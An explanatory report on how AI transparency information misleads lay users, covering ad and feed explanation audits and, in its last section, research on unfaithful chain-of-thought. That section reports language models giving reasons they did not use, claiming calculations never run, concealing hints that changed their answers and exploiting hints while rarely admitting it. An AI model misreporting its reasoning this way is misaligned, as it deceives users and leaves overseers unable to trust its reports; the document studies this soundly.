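# How transparency information from AI systems confuses and misleads lay users

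## What AI systems tell their users, and how it can fail them

Transparency information is anything that an AI system or its provider tells users about how the system works, what it did, how reliable it is or whether AI is involved at all. Examples include the reasons in a loan refusal letter when software scored the application, the tag that marks a video as AI-made, the percentage beside a chatbot's answer and the standing warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Companies publish such information to win trust, satisfy curiosity or comply with the law. Researchers have been slow to study whether the people who receive it understand it. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that evaluated ways of explaining AI. Only 22% of those papers reported any study with users.

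A lay user is a person with no training in AI who uses an AI system or is affected by one. A loan applicant counts even if she never sees the software that scores her. Most people fit this description. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey across 47 countries, found that 66% of people regularly and intentionally use AI, but only two in five report any training or education in it. About half said they do not feel they understand AI, yet three in five said they can use it effectively. McAreavey and colleagues add that designers cannot assume lay users are numerate, literate or technically competent.

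Much of the information lay users see consists of explanations, which give reasons for a particular output or decision. Examples include a lender's refusal notice and the explanation that Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button opens for each advertisement. Disclosures state facts about the system or the content, such as that AI made it. AI labels are disclosures, and they spread in 2026. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that YouTube began to label some undeclared photorealistic AI content automatically and that Google added a "How this ad was made" panel. *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (Friedman, 2026) describes new guidelines on when providers must label.

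Some chatbots also state their confidence or their limits, and many link to sources so that users can check an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports on interviews and a survey of 1,000 people. It found that users consider sources crucial but worry about their reliability and the work of checking them, and that users interpret "AI confidence" in diverse and ambiguous ways. Some chatbots show a reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, though products often show only a summary.

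### Hard to understand, or misleading

Transparency information may be so hard to understand that users learn nothing from it. It may also be misleading, meaning it tends to leave users with a false belief, even if every sentence in it is true. Either problem can occur without the other.

McAreavey and colleagues built a heating app, Squid, that learned from a household's own adjustments how warm people wanted a room at a given energy price. The app displayed what it had learned in accurate charts. One plotted the temperature a household would choose if energy were free against the household's sensitivity to price, with a region around the estimate to show uncertainty. A participant said he had "no clue what it's trying to show". He learned nothing from the chart, but it didn't mislead him, and he knew that he didn't understand it.

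An explanation can be easy to read and still mislead. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements without choosing any location. Facebook still told recipients that there may be other reasons for the ad, including that the advertiser wanted to reach adults living in or near a particular place, which was wherever the recipient was. A reader who concludes that the advertiser picked the place is wrong, although the word "may" keeps the explanation from being strictly false.

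The same chart can also confuse some users and mislead others. Squid drew a band around its predicted temperatures to show the prediction's uncertainty. Some participants found the band confusing. One misread it as "our comfort zone", with her lowest and highest desired temperatures at the edges, although the chart was correct.

Researchers do not agree on what "misleading" covers. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) note that some researchers have studied explanations with no content and others have studied explanations doctored to hide a model's unfairness, while they study accurate explanations that people over-interpret. Andreou and colleagues call an ad explanation misleading if it lists as possible a criterion the advertiser never used. That is a property of the text, so researchers can check it without asking readers. A definition based on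 users' beliefs is wider and closer to what matters, but harder to test because researchers have to find out what users believe.

### One refused loan

A hypothetical example shows how the remaining terms differ. Ruth applies for a loan from a lender whose software awards points on three factors and approves anyone who scores at least 600. She scores 540.

| Factor | Ruth's record | Ruth's points | Average points of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
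|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt repayments | 45% of income | 208 | 250 | 42 |
| Late payments in two years | Two | 195 | 210 | 15 |
| Time at current address | 14 months | 137 | 140 | 3 |
| Total | | 540 | 600 | 60 |

The last column compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. This method comes from *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices.

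Suppose the lender writes, "One reason we declined your application is the length of time at your current address." The notice is comprehensible, because a lay user can say correctly what it means. It is also correct, because every factor it names did play a part. But it is incomplete, because complete information includes every factor that mattered to the outcome, and the notice does not account for 57 of the 60 missing points. It is also misleading. If Ruth stays at her address until she earns the maximum for it, say 150 points, and nothing else changes, she will have 553 points and the lender will refuse her again. The CFPB forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, though it also considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help.

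Now suppose the lender hides nothing. Its software divides the three factors into forty bands, each with its own weight, and the lender prints all forty under their internal codes. The list is complete and correct, but Ruth can do very little with it. She would have to find her three bands, add up their weights and somehow learn what other applicants scored. McAreavey and colleagues make the same point about a decision tree with thousands of branches, which nobody can take in as a whole even though anyone can inspect each step. People also struggle with far smaller models. In a 2023 experiment, Xuan and colleagues showed participants an entire model, either a decision tree or an equation with seven factors and a table of its weights. Half of the participants correctly judged a statement that they could check against the model.

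A lender could also give Ruth a reason that is easy to understand but false, such as "too many recent applications for credit" when the software never used that factor. She might then stop applying elsewhere for a year, which would not improve her score.

Information is faithful if the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the output. Even a complete and correct notice can be unfaithful. Imagine that the lender writes: "Your late payments worried us, and your debts and short time at your address then confirmed the concern." The notice correctly lists all three factors that counted, but the software just added up points, without worrying or considering any factor first. Ruth will suppose that the late payments caused her rejection, although winning back all 15 of those points would only bring her score to 555. A language model's explanation of its own answer can be unfaithful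 in the same way, and users are poorly placed to notice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated whether various explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They gave the best ratings to explanations written after the answer and separately from the reasoning that had led to it. They gave the worst to reasoning traces, which 56.5% of responses called helpful. A trace may be unfaithful too, but nothing ties a separately written explanation to the process that produced the answer.

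Finally, the lender might send Ruth the three shortfalls from the table, accurately described as points in a sum, and add that it neither reviews decisions nor accepts new applications from people it has declined. This notice passes every test so far, but it is not actionable. Actionable information lets the user change or contest the outcome, and Ruth can do neither with this lender. Much real transparency information has the same problem. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) recorded 210 transparency cues in the mobile apps of six social platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It coded 82% of the cues as helping to make the system legible, but 55% as offering no direct action and only 5% as offering a way to contest anything. It did not assess whether the cues were true.

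A kinder lender would tell Ruth that reducing her repayments to 25% of her income would earn her 268 points for debt and bring her score to exactly 600. But people can misread even good notices of this kind. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine lay people about an AI score for a credit-limit increase. One explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score, and seven of the nine thought the factors in it were the most important ones behind the original score. In Ruth's case that would be true, but only by coincidence, because the easiest factor to change isn't always the one that lowered the score most. Another explanation showed how much each factor had added to or subtracted from the score. Four participants thought these figures showed which way each factor should move, and one reasoned that factors with negative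 contributions must be too low. By that reasoning, Ruth should borrow more. She would probably realize that was wrong, but she might not if the factor were unfamiliar.

### How researchers find out

A field study follows people who use a working product in their own lives or jobs, so it is good for finding out whether they look at the information at all. In early 2023, 18 people in ten English households used Squid, an app-controlled radiator valve, for seven weeks. McAreavey and colleagues interviewed them, read their diaries and logged their actions. Participants could mostly explain what the system learned from them, but they ranked the page with the detailed charts as the feature they used least. The study cannot give a rate for the wider population. It also cannot establish a cause, since no comparison group used Squid without the charts and everyone had a training session at the start.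 All but one participant had post-secondary education, and all called themselves confident with technology. A less educated group would probably not have read the charts better, which makes the bad results more telling. The use of simulated energy prices makes them less telling, since one participant thought real prices would have made people look more closely.

An audit is an outside test that compares what a product tells users with what it did, often using test accounts or donated data. In an audit published in 2018, Andreou and colleagues had 35 volunteers install a browser extension that collected 26,173 advertisements with Facebook's explanations. The researchers could not tell from this data whether an explanation was right, because only the advertiser knows whom it targeted. So they ran their own campaigns aimed at the volunteers and compared Facebook's explanations with the criteria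 they had set. In 65 campaigns they specified no location, but every explanation they got back named one. The volunteers were colleagues and relatives rather than a representative sample of Facebook's users, but even one wrong explanation is enough to show that the explanations can fail. An audit cannot prove that they never fail, however many correct explanations it finds.

*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) lists five kinds of audit, including audits of a platform's code and audits with automated accounts that imitate users. Comparing an explanation with the system behind it does not show how readers understood it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's feed with test accounts, cautions that a platform control may have an effect big enough for an audit to detect but still fall short of what users expect. Results also go out of date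 quickly, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which is subtitled "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings".

In a laboratory experiment, which may be online, researchers set the task and know the right answers. For their 2023 study, Xuan and colleagues recruited 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had negligible or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them four types of explanation for predictions of disease risk. The models were simple enough for the researchers to verify that every explanation was faithful. For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". On the settled statements, 85% were right about a plot of how two measurements changed the prediction, and 68% about a bar chart of each factor's importance. On the open statements, participants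 did best with explanations that showed the smallest change that would alter the prediction, but only 39% were right, and guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. With the plot and the bar chart, the two types they understood best, they did significantly worse than guessing.

Because the same people saw all four types in random order, the differences very likely come from the explanations. An experimenter can also compare how well users think they understand (felt understanding) with how well they do when tested. Experimenters know which outputs are wrong, so they can also measure appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

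This control makes the study less like ordinary use. Participants spent about 13 minutes on other people's test results, with nothing at stake, and it is unclear whether they would have opened such an explanation at home. The questions may even cause the error, since someone who agrees that body mass index and glucose were the "most influential" factors might never have thought so unprompted. The nine interviews about credit limits have the same weakness, because the interviewer asked questions that participants could not answer from the explanation, and a cooperative person will try to answer anyway.

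## Completeness and correctness: why an ad or video was shown

Ruth's lender used three factors, which she could have read about in a minute. Many more factors determine which ads a Facebook user sees, and no single party controls them. Andreou and colleagues divide them into three processes.

Facebook first collects the pages a user likes, the ads she clicks and many of the websites she visits, and infers attributes from them, such as "new parents" or an interest in photography. At the time of the 2018 audit, data brokers such as Acxiom supplied 45% of the attributes offered to American advertisers. Next, an advertiser selects an audience, either by combining attributes or by uploading a list of customers' email addresses or phone numbers. Finally, whenever someone is due to see an ad, Facebook runs an auction among the campaigns that could reach her. The winner depends on the bids, each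 campaign's goal and Facebook's own matching algorithm.

A woman may see an ad for hiking boots because Facebook has inferred that she hikes, a shop asked to reach hikers, and a rival shop bid a cent less. The "Why am I seeing this?" button described only the shop's request. A separate page, Ad Preferences, listed traits that Facebook had inferred, and nothing explained the auction. Even a fully correct explanation from the button would therefore have been incomplete. Leaving out the auction is understandable, since a full account would have to cover every competing bid.

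### The 2018 audit of Facebook

The researchers knew the true targeting of an ad shown to the audit's 35 volunteers only if it came from one of their own campaigns. They ran 135 campaigns, all bland invitations to vacation in places such as Saarbrücken or Nice. For most of them, they bid €25 per thousand views, more than three times what Facebook suggested, so that the ads would reach the volunteers. Ads from 96 campaigns did, which produced 254 explanations to compare with the actual targeting. The audit judged Facebook's explanations by five properties.

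| Property | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | Each recipient sees the attributes that apply to her | Present: when a campaign accepted either of two interests, recipients saw only their own |
| Completeness | The explanation lists every attribute the advertiser used that applies to the recipient | Absent: it never listed more than one, apart from possible reasons such as age and location |
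| Correctness | The advertiser used every attribute listed, including those listed as possible | Sometimes absent: Facebook added locations |
| Consistency | Recipients with the same relevant attributes see the same explanation | No exceptions found |
| Determinism | A recipient sees the same explanation each time for the same targeting | Mostly present: 3% of the ads that a user saw repeatedly came with different explanations |

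Completeness here covers only the advertiser's choices, and Facebook's explanations were still incomplete. In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three attributes at once, but every explanation named only one. When the researchers excluded people with a certain attribute, the explanations did not mention the exclusion. If an attribute came from a data broker, Facebook named the broker but not the attribute. For instance, Acxiom let advertisers target people by their liquid assets, but a recipient would have learned only that Acxiom had provided some data.

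Facebook seemed to choose the one attribute by a simple rule. Among attributes of the same type, it showed the most common one in all 52 explanations that tested this. Among different types, demographic attributes took precedence, followed by interests, uploaded customer lists, and behaviors. The researchers call the rule only likely because they tested some combinations just once. If it is right, Facebook's choice was close to the least helpful one available. A recipient learns much more about why she saw an ad from an attribute that 1% of users have than from one that 90% have. Behaviors also came last even though, in earlier research that Andreou and colleagues cite, people often considered them more sensitive than demographic attributes.

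An advertiser could exploit the rule. Suppose a debt company wants to reach the four million people whom Facebook has marked as interested in bankruptcy. If it targets only that interest, any recipient can press the button and read about it. So the company also requires an interest in video games, which 915 million users had at the time of the audit. If three million people have both interests, the company loses a quarter of its audience, but everyone who remains now reads that it wants to reach people interested in video games.

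This explanation is correct, because the company did require that interest, but it explains almost nothing. About one in 300 of the 915 million people interested in video games is in the audience, compared with three in four of the people interested in bankruptcy. The company could keep more of its audience by adding an even more common interest. If it were hiding a behavior, any interest would probably work, even an uncommon one. Andreou and colleagues warned that malicious advertisers could use this trick, but they did not report finding any who had.

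The researchers doubted that Facebook meant to mislead anyone when it named locations that no advertiser had chosen. They suspected that its software filled an empty field with the recipient's current location.

The Ad Preferences page did better on correctness and worse on detail. When the researchers created an account and liked 22 pages, Facebook inferred 27 interests and plausibly attributed each to a liked page on a related subject. But 97% of the 9,929 such explanations from the volunteers' accounts were vague. They typically mentioned "a page" or "an ad" without identifying it, so a user who disliked an inference could not tell which like or click had caused it.

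Facebook later filled some of these gaps. According to Digiday's *Ad buyers see gaps in Facebook's new ad-transparency tool*, a redesign showed users which of their contact details an advertiser had uploaded, and sometimes which broker had supplied the data. But by then, a bigger change was under way in how advertisers chose their audiences.

### When software chooses the audience

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, introduced Advantage+ audience, a tool that finds an audience for advertisers who supply no detailed criteria. It selects people based on what they have browsed and bought and how similar users responded to ads. Between 2022 and 2024 Meta also removed thousands of the categories advertisers could choose from, partly because of lawsuits over discrimination. When an advertiser makes few choices, an explanation that describes those choices contains little information.

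Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, looked for signs of this problem in 3,868 ads and their explanations, which 201 Facebook users shared in early 2024. Ads for local businesses were a convenient test, because somebody must have decided to show them to people nearby. For 67% of these ads, the explanation gave only generic criteria (age, gender, language and a location no narrower than the United States), so a person who saw an ad for a nearby dentist might read only that the dentist wanted to reach adults in the United States.

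That explanation could be a complete and correct record of what the dentist typed into Meta's form. But it is a badly incomplete answer to the question on the button, because it fits nearly every adult in the country. Castleman and Korolova hypothesize that the shift to AI is to blame. Meta doesn't disclose which ads use Advantage+, so they had to treat generic explanations as an indirect sign of it. A business owner who skipped the targeting page and left the rest to Meta's auction would produce the same generic explanation.

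Generic explanations also don't help users who want different ads. If the reason given for an ad is an interest, Meta links to a button marked "See less". If the reason is a visit to an advertiser's website, Meta links to a setting for advertisers' lists. But if the only reason given is that the user is over 18 and lives in the United States, there is no setting to change.

The study also tested "See less". Participants shared a few ads from their feeds in each of three rounds about a week apart. In the second round, the researchers asked a random half to choose "See less" for either parenting or body weight control. The table gives the average share of ads on the topic, with loosely related ads counting as half.

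| Topic | Participants | Before | A week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control | Marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control | Did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the button does nothing. On both topics, people who used it ended up better off relative to the others, by roughly eight percentage points for parenting and six for weight control. Only 74 people used it, and each shared seven or eight ads per round, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

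The researchers also made it harder for the button to reduce ads. They asked participants who had seen no ads on their topic to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, because real people go on browsing after they change a setting. Those visits probably explain much of the rise in weight-control ads in both groups. Still, Facebook's help page promised users fewer ads on a topic they had marked. Someone who asked for fewer diet ads and got three times as many would still be disappointed, even if she learned that she might otherwise have got five times as many.

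Castleman and Korolova suggest that the button might be weak because of how ads are now targeted. It stops advertisers from targeting a user by her interest in a topic, which made sense when advertisers did that, but software that learns from browsing and purchases can find the same person without using that interest. One result fits this explanation. Among participants who asked to see fewer parenting ads, the share of those ads rose slightly for women aged 25 to 45, from 15.5% to 18.3%, and fell for everyone else, from 18.7% to 4.1%. Women of that age are the most likely to be new parents, so the system may have kept treating them as new parents. The groups were small, and the result was significant only by a lenient standard. There was no such difference for weight-control ads.

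### TikTok's reasons for a video

TikTok's software ranks the ordinary videos in For You, the app's main feed. No advertiser chooses the audience for these videos, so TikTok has only its own decision to explain. In December 2022 it announced a "Why this video" panel in the share menu. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) lists the kinds of reasons the panel would give, including what users had watched, liked, shared, searched for or commented on, the accounts they followed, and what was recent or popular in their region.

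In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked TikTok's reasons using automated accounts whose every action they knew. The explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Many of the personal reasons did not match what the accounts had done. One account never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

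This is a worse failure than Facebook's invented locations. According to Social Media Today, the panel originally introduced its reasons with the words "may include". That wording leaves open whether a reason influenced the recommendation, but a statement that the account had commented is still either true or false. The abstract of the audit does not give a cause. Perhaps TikTok used one sentence for several kinds of interaction, since its announcement grouped comments with likes, shares and searches.

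A person who never comments would spot the mistake and might then distrust the whole panel, but someone who comments now and then has no way to notice it. If she wanted fewer videos about dieting, she might stop commenting on them and wonder why they kept appearing.

The figure of 34% may no longer hold. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports an attempt in early 2025 to repeat older audits of what shapes the feed. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team had left out parts of its code, and another's link was broken. Watching a video now influenced recommendations more than following its creator, which the earlier audits had found to be the strongest signal. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the original study.

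When the replication team requested its accounts' data from TikTok, it also found that most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing. The same was true of accounts that people operated by hand. An audit in a web browser may therefore test signals that TikTok never recorded and wrongly conclude that they have little effect. The missing records can't explain the phantom comments, because failing to record actions doesn't create new ones. The team took only measurement methods from Mousavi and colleagues and did not recheck TikTok's explanations, so it is unclear whether TikTok has fixed them.

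### A control that mostly worked

The 2026 experiment in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated phones instead of using the website. It also copied one account's viewing history to others, so that several accounts could start from the same point. Each account then behaved differently, and any difference in the feeds could be attributed to that behavior.

The researchers first trained accounts by searching for cooking videos and watching every one that appeared. Cooking then made up 44.5% of a trained account's feed, against 8.5% for an account with no such history. Next, copies of the trained accounts responded to cooking videos in different ways during a test of 200 videos per account. Cooking filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested" after each cooking video.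 This last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no cooking history.

Across 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten and made no clear difference in five. Its effect also held up better when accounts started watching the topic again. Significantly more of the topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping, but in only five after pressing the button. The paper's term for this return is "relapse", which fits someone trying to avoid betting videos, but if someone has simply regained an interest in cooking, the feed is working as it should.

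The two studies are too different to show that TikTok respects its users' wishes and Meta ignores them. The TikTok accounts pressed the button after every video on the topic, while Meta's users changed one setting once, and many then visited advertisers' websites. The TikTok experiment also counted 400 videos for each kind of behavior, so it could detect effects too small to show up in the seven or eight ads per person in the Meta study. But it didn't capture human irritation or forgetfulness, and the TikTok paper accepts that real users may still have found the button ineffective.

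The difference may also have a technical cause. "Not Interested" goes to the system that ranks the videos. "See less" restricts a category that advertisers can use, but the system that picks the audience may no longer need that category.

TikTok's "Not Interested" button worked whether or not the app's explanations were true. A user can reject a video without knowing why it appeared, so a platform could give people real control without explaining its recommendations. But she has to find the button, which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, and she needs some idea of what it does. Guo and Wei found that only 9% of the cues they recorded specified how widely an action would apply or how long it would last. A user who presses "Not Interested" on a video of a man frying an egg can only guess whether she has rejected videos of eggs, of that man or of cooking in general.

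### What platforms show now, and why it is brief

Meta now tries to explain more than the advertiser's choices. In *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023), it announced that "Why am I seeing this ad?" would also summarize a user's activity, on and off Meta's services, into topics that "may inform" its machine-learning models. Meta extended this version to Instagram in stages, ending with its short videos in April 2025. In June 2026 it added a separate page, "About this ad", for details such as who paid and whether AI made the images, according to an update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025).

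Meta's ad explanations are fairly good compared with its competitors'. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,511 ad explanations that users in Germany received, most of them on Facebook. An EU law now requires platforms to state the main reasons for showing an ad. Facebook and Instagram gave relatively consistent and detailed notices. YouTube's were mostly generic, and in the researchers' own campaigns they omitted some of the criteria used. X sometimes stated that the reason was "not available", which is unhelpful but not misleading.

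Meta's notices are detailed, but the details are not always the important ones. Demographics, time and location were the most common reasons given on every platform. Interests and past activity made up 33% of the reasons on Instagram and about 8% on Facebook, though the researchers warn that their data collection on Facebook was patchy. All the platforms were vague about where their data came from.

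Inaccuracies like the invented locations have appeared elsewhere. Platforms now keep public libraries of the ads they have run. Benzaamia and colleagues found that these libraries attribute every targeting choice to the advertiser, but the researchers' test campaigns showed that the platforms' own software had made some of those choices. Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, based on walkthroughs and Australian data, that Meta's explanations do not always match how its system works.

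The list of things to explain also keeps growing. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would start using people's conversations with its chatbot to choose ads and posts, so someone who asked for help with a family vacation might see hotel ads. Meta's privacy manager, Christy Harris, said the company wanted to be "super transparent" and give people notice before the change. But users can't learn from a general notice whether a chat led to a particular hotel ad, and a complete explanation of that ad would have to include this.

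Platforms defend short explanations mainly by arguing that full ones would be unreadable. TikTok said it had broken down its reasons to make technical details easier to understand. *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, 2023) describes the difficulties of building Meta's tool. Several models feed into one another, use extremely complex inputs, and connect a user's activity to ads in ways that make no intuitive sense. The explanation also has to appear within a second or two, while the user is still looking at the ad. Outside critics partly agree with the platforms. Andreou and colleagues accept that a full list of attributes might overwhelm someone who is merely curious.

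This is a good defense of giving few reasons, but not of the failures that the audits found. Facebook could have named the rarest attribute instead of the most common one in the same number of words. Its invented locations and TikTok's reminder that a video was popular in the user's country made the explanations longer. A platform might argue that the rarest attribute is often the most private, and that a user may not want "interested in bankruptcy" on her screen where a colleague could see it. But she would have to open a menu to read the explanation, and an advertiser has already used the attribute.

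Complexity is a better excuse for Meta's newer explanations than for those from 2018, when Facebook had the advertiser's choices on file and could have copied them out. When a model draws on thousands of signals, there may be no short list that is both complete and readable, so an explanation that takes a second or two to read has to leave some out. The company can still choose whether to show what distinguished this user from others or what is safest to say.

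### Can an explanation mislead if every sentence in it is true?

Facebook's explanation that a debt company wants to reach people interested in video games is true. If a user concludes that her finances had nothing to do with why she saw the ad, the mistake is arguably hers, because Facebook wrote "One reason", which implies that there may be others.

The phrase "one reason" is too weak a warning because it doesn't suggest that the missing reason is the important one. She pressed the button to find out why the company had chosen her, and a reason that applies to 915 million people doesn't explain that. The sentence makes a false belief likely and gives her no means of correcting it, so it is misleading by the definition used here, though only incomplete by the narrower definition that Andreou and colleagues use.

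If she acted on the explanation and had Facebook remove her interest in video games, the ad would stop, because the company targeted only people interested in both games and bankruptcy. She would take this as proof that games were the cause. But another debt company that required only an interest in bankruptcy could still reach her.

The word "may" can also mislead, because users cannot tell whether the company is unsure or already knows the answer. Facebook's records showed that the advertiser had chosen no location, so using "may" to present this as an open question was deceptive, or at best careless. When Meta writes that a user's activity "may inform" its models, the doubt could be genuine, because it may not be possible to determine in a second or two which activity counted.

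Purely generic explanations are harder to classify because their effect depends on the reader. "This advertiser wants to reach adults in the United States" misleads a reader who thinks it is the whole answer and concludes that everyone saw the ad. A reader who ignores the explanation learns nothing from it but is not misled. There is some evidence that many people are wary. In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to judge explanations from four platforms in imagined situations. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Such doubt might keep them from mistaking a partial answer for a complete one, but it would not tell them what was missing.

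Nobody knows how many recipients believed that an advertiser had picked their location, because Andreou and colleagues left the study of users' reactions for later research.

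## Faithfulness: whether a chatbot's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

Andreou and colleagues could check Facebook's explanations because they had set the targeting themselves. Researchers can't check a chatbot's stated reasoning this way because nobody sets the steps its language model follows. The model's methods develop during training, and even its developers understand them only in part. To test whether the stated reasoning is faithful, researchers have to look inside the model or infer from its behavior what influenced it. They also have to decide which text to test, because users can interpret three different texts as the model's thinking.

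### The trace, the summary and the answer to "why?"

A model that writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, generates its answer from both the question and the trace, so a calculation in the trace can affect the answer. The makers of the leading chatbots mostly withhold the trace and show a summary or nothing. If a user later asks the chatbot why it gave an answer, it writes a new explanation.

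According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Developers can get only a summary, and Anthropic says it summarizes the reasoning to prevent misuse. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Newer Claude models return no summary unless the developer asks for one, so two apps built on the same model may show their users different amounts of its reasoning.

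ChatGPT also shows a summary, and the model that writes it blocks harmful content, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. OpenAI advises other companies to do the same, because a raw trace might contain harmful material or information the company doesn't want users to see, such as the developer's instructions. But users may have good reason to want to see those instructions. If a shop told its chatbot to favor the shop's own brand, the summary might leave this out even if the trace mentioned it.

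Google replaced the detailed reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries in its developer tools, according to *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a complaint on its developer forum. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, instead showed users its R1 model's full reasoning trace. The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reports that this was very popular, and that some users found it helpful for checking how the model had reached its conclusion.

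The essay attributes two further motives to OpenAI for hiding its traces. One is commercial, since competitors could train cheaper models on them. The other is that a company that displays traces will be tempted to train its model to keep them presentable, which could teach the model to leave out what overseers need to see. This second motive is a serious reason to hide traces from users, though hiding them does not make the summaries more accurate. Anthropic maintains that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users cannot check this without the trace.

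A summary can therefore mislead either by misrepresenting the trace or by accurately summarizing a trace that misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

### Plausible and faithful

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One calculation estimated the total while another, running in parallel, determined its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a final 5, for example, give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

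This explanation is plausible because it makes sense and leads to the right answer, but it isn't faithful because Claude did not add the numbers that way. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such a guide.

The difference matters mainly to someone who wants to know when to trust the model. If she believes that Claude carries digits, she might expect it to make mistakes where a child would, when its real mistakes might come from a rough estimate that is ten too high. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the total, since she can check it with the school method.

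When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no evidence of one inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. A reader would think Claude had derived the answer, when it had started from the hint. Its reasoning was faithful on an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, and the researchers could see the intermediate step (the square root of 64) inside the model.

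This method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so Claude may have done some calculation that the researchers missed. They also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. That is too slow for checking ordinary conversations, and most research on faithfulness uses a test that takes less work.

### The hint test

The hint test requires only a model's output. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It works as follows:

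1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to a wrong answer, say C. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C.
3. If the model switches to C, conclude that the hint influenced it. Set aside all other cases.
4. Check whether the new trace acknowledges the hint.

Only the hint changed between the two questions, so it very probably caused the switch. If the trace contains only arguments for C on its merits and no mention of the professor, it leaves out what decided the answer and cannot be faithful. But the test can't show that a trace is faithful, because a trace that mentions the professor may still be wrong about everything else.

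The best-known version of this test appears in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not a sign of openness. In a further experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

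Young's own results look better. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in the later one, but this does not show that models became more faithful. Young suggests that the later hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledging them was looser, and the model may have changed. The scores also depend on how the traces are judged. Young's main figures come from a language model that decided whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to other models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The exact rates are therefore doubtful,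 but by either method every model sometimes failed to acknowledge a hint that had changed its answer.

The main judge's results also varied with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model itself chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists C as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% |
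| Someone got C from the answer key without authorization | 79.4% |

The hints at the top of the table resemble things people tell chatbots every day, such as their doctor's opinion or what the chatbot said last week. The second method gave 97.3% for the professor, so the traces apparently almost always mentioned him. But the main judge classified only about half of them as relying on his opinion. The others presumably mentioned him and then argued for C on other grounds. A reader of such a trace would know that the professor had come up, but not that his opinion had determined the answer.

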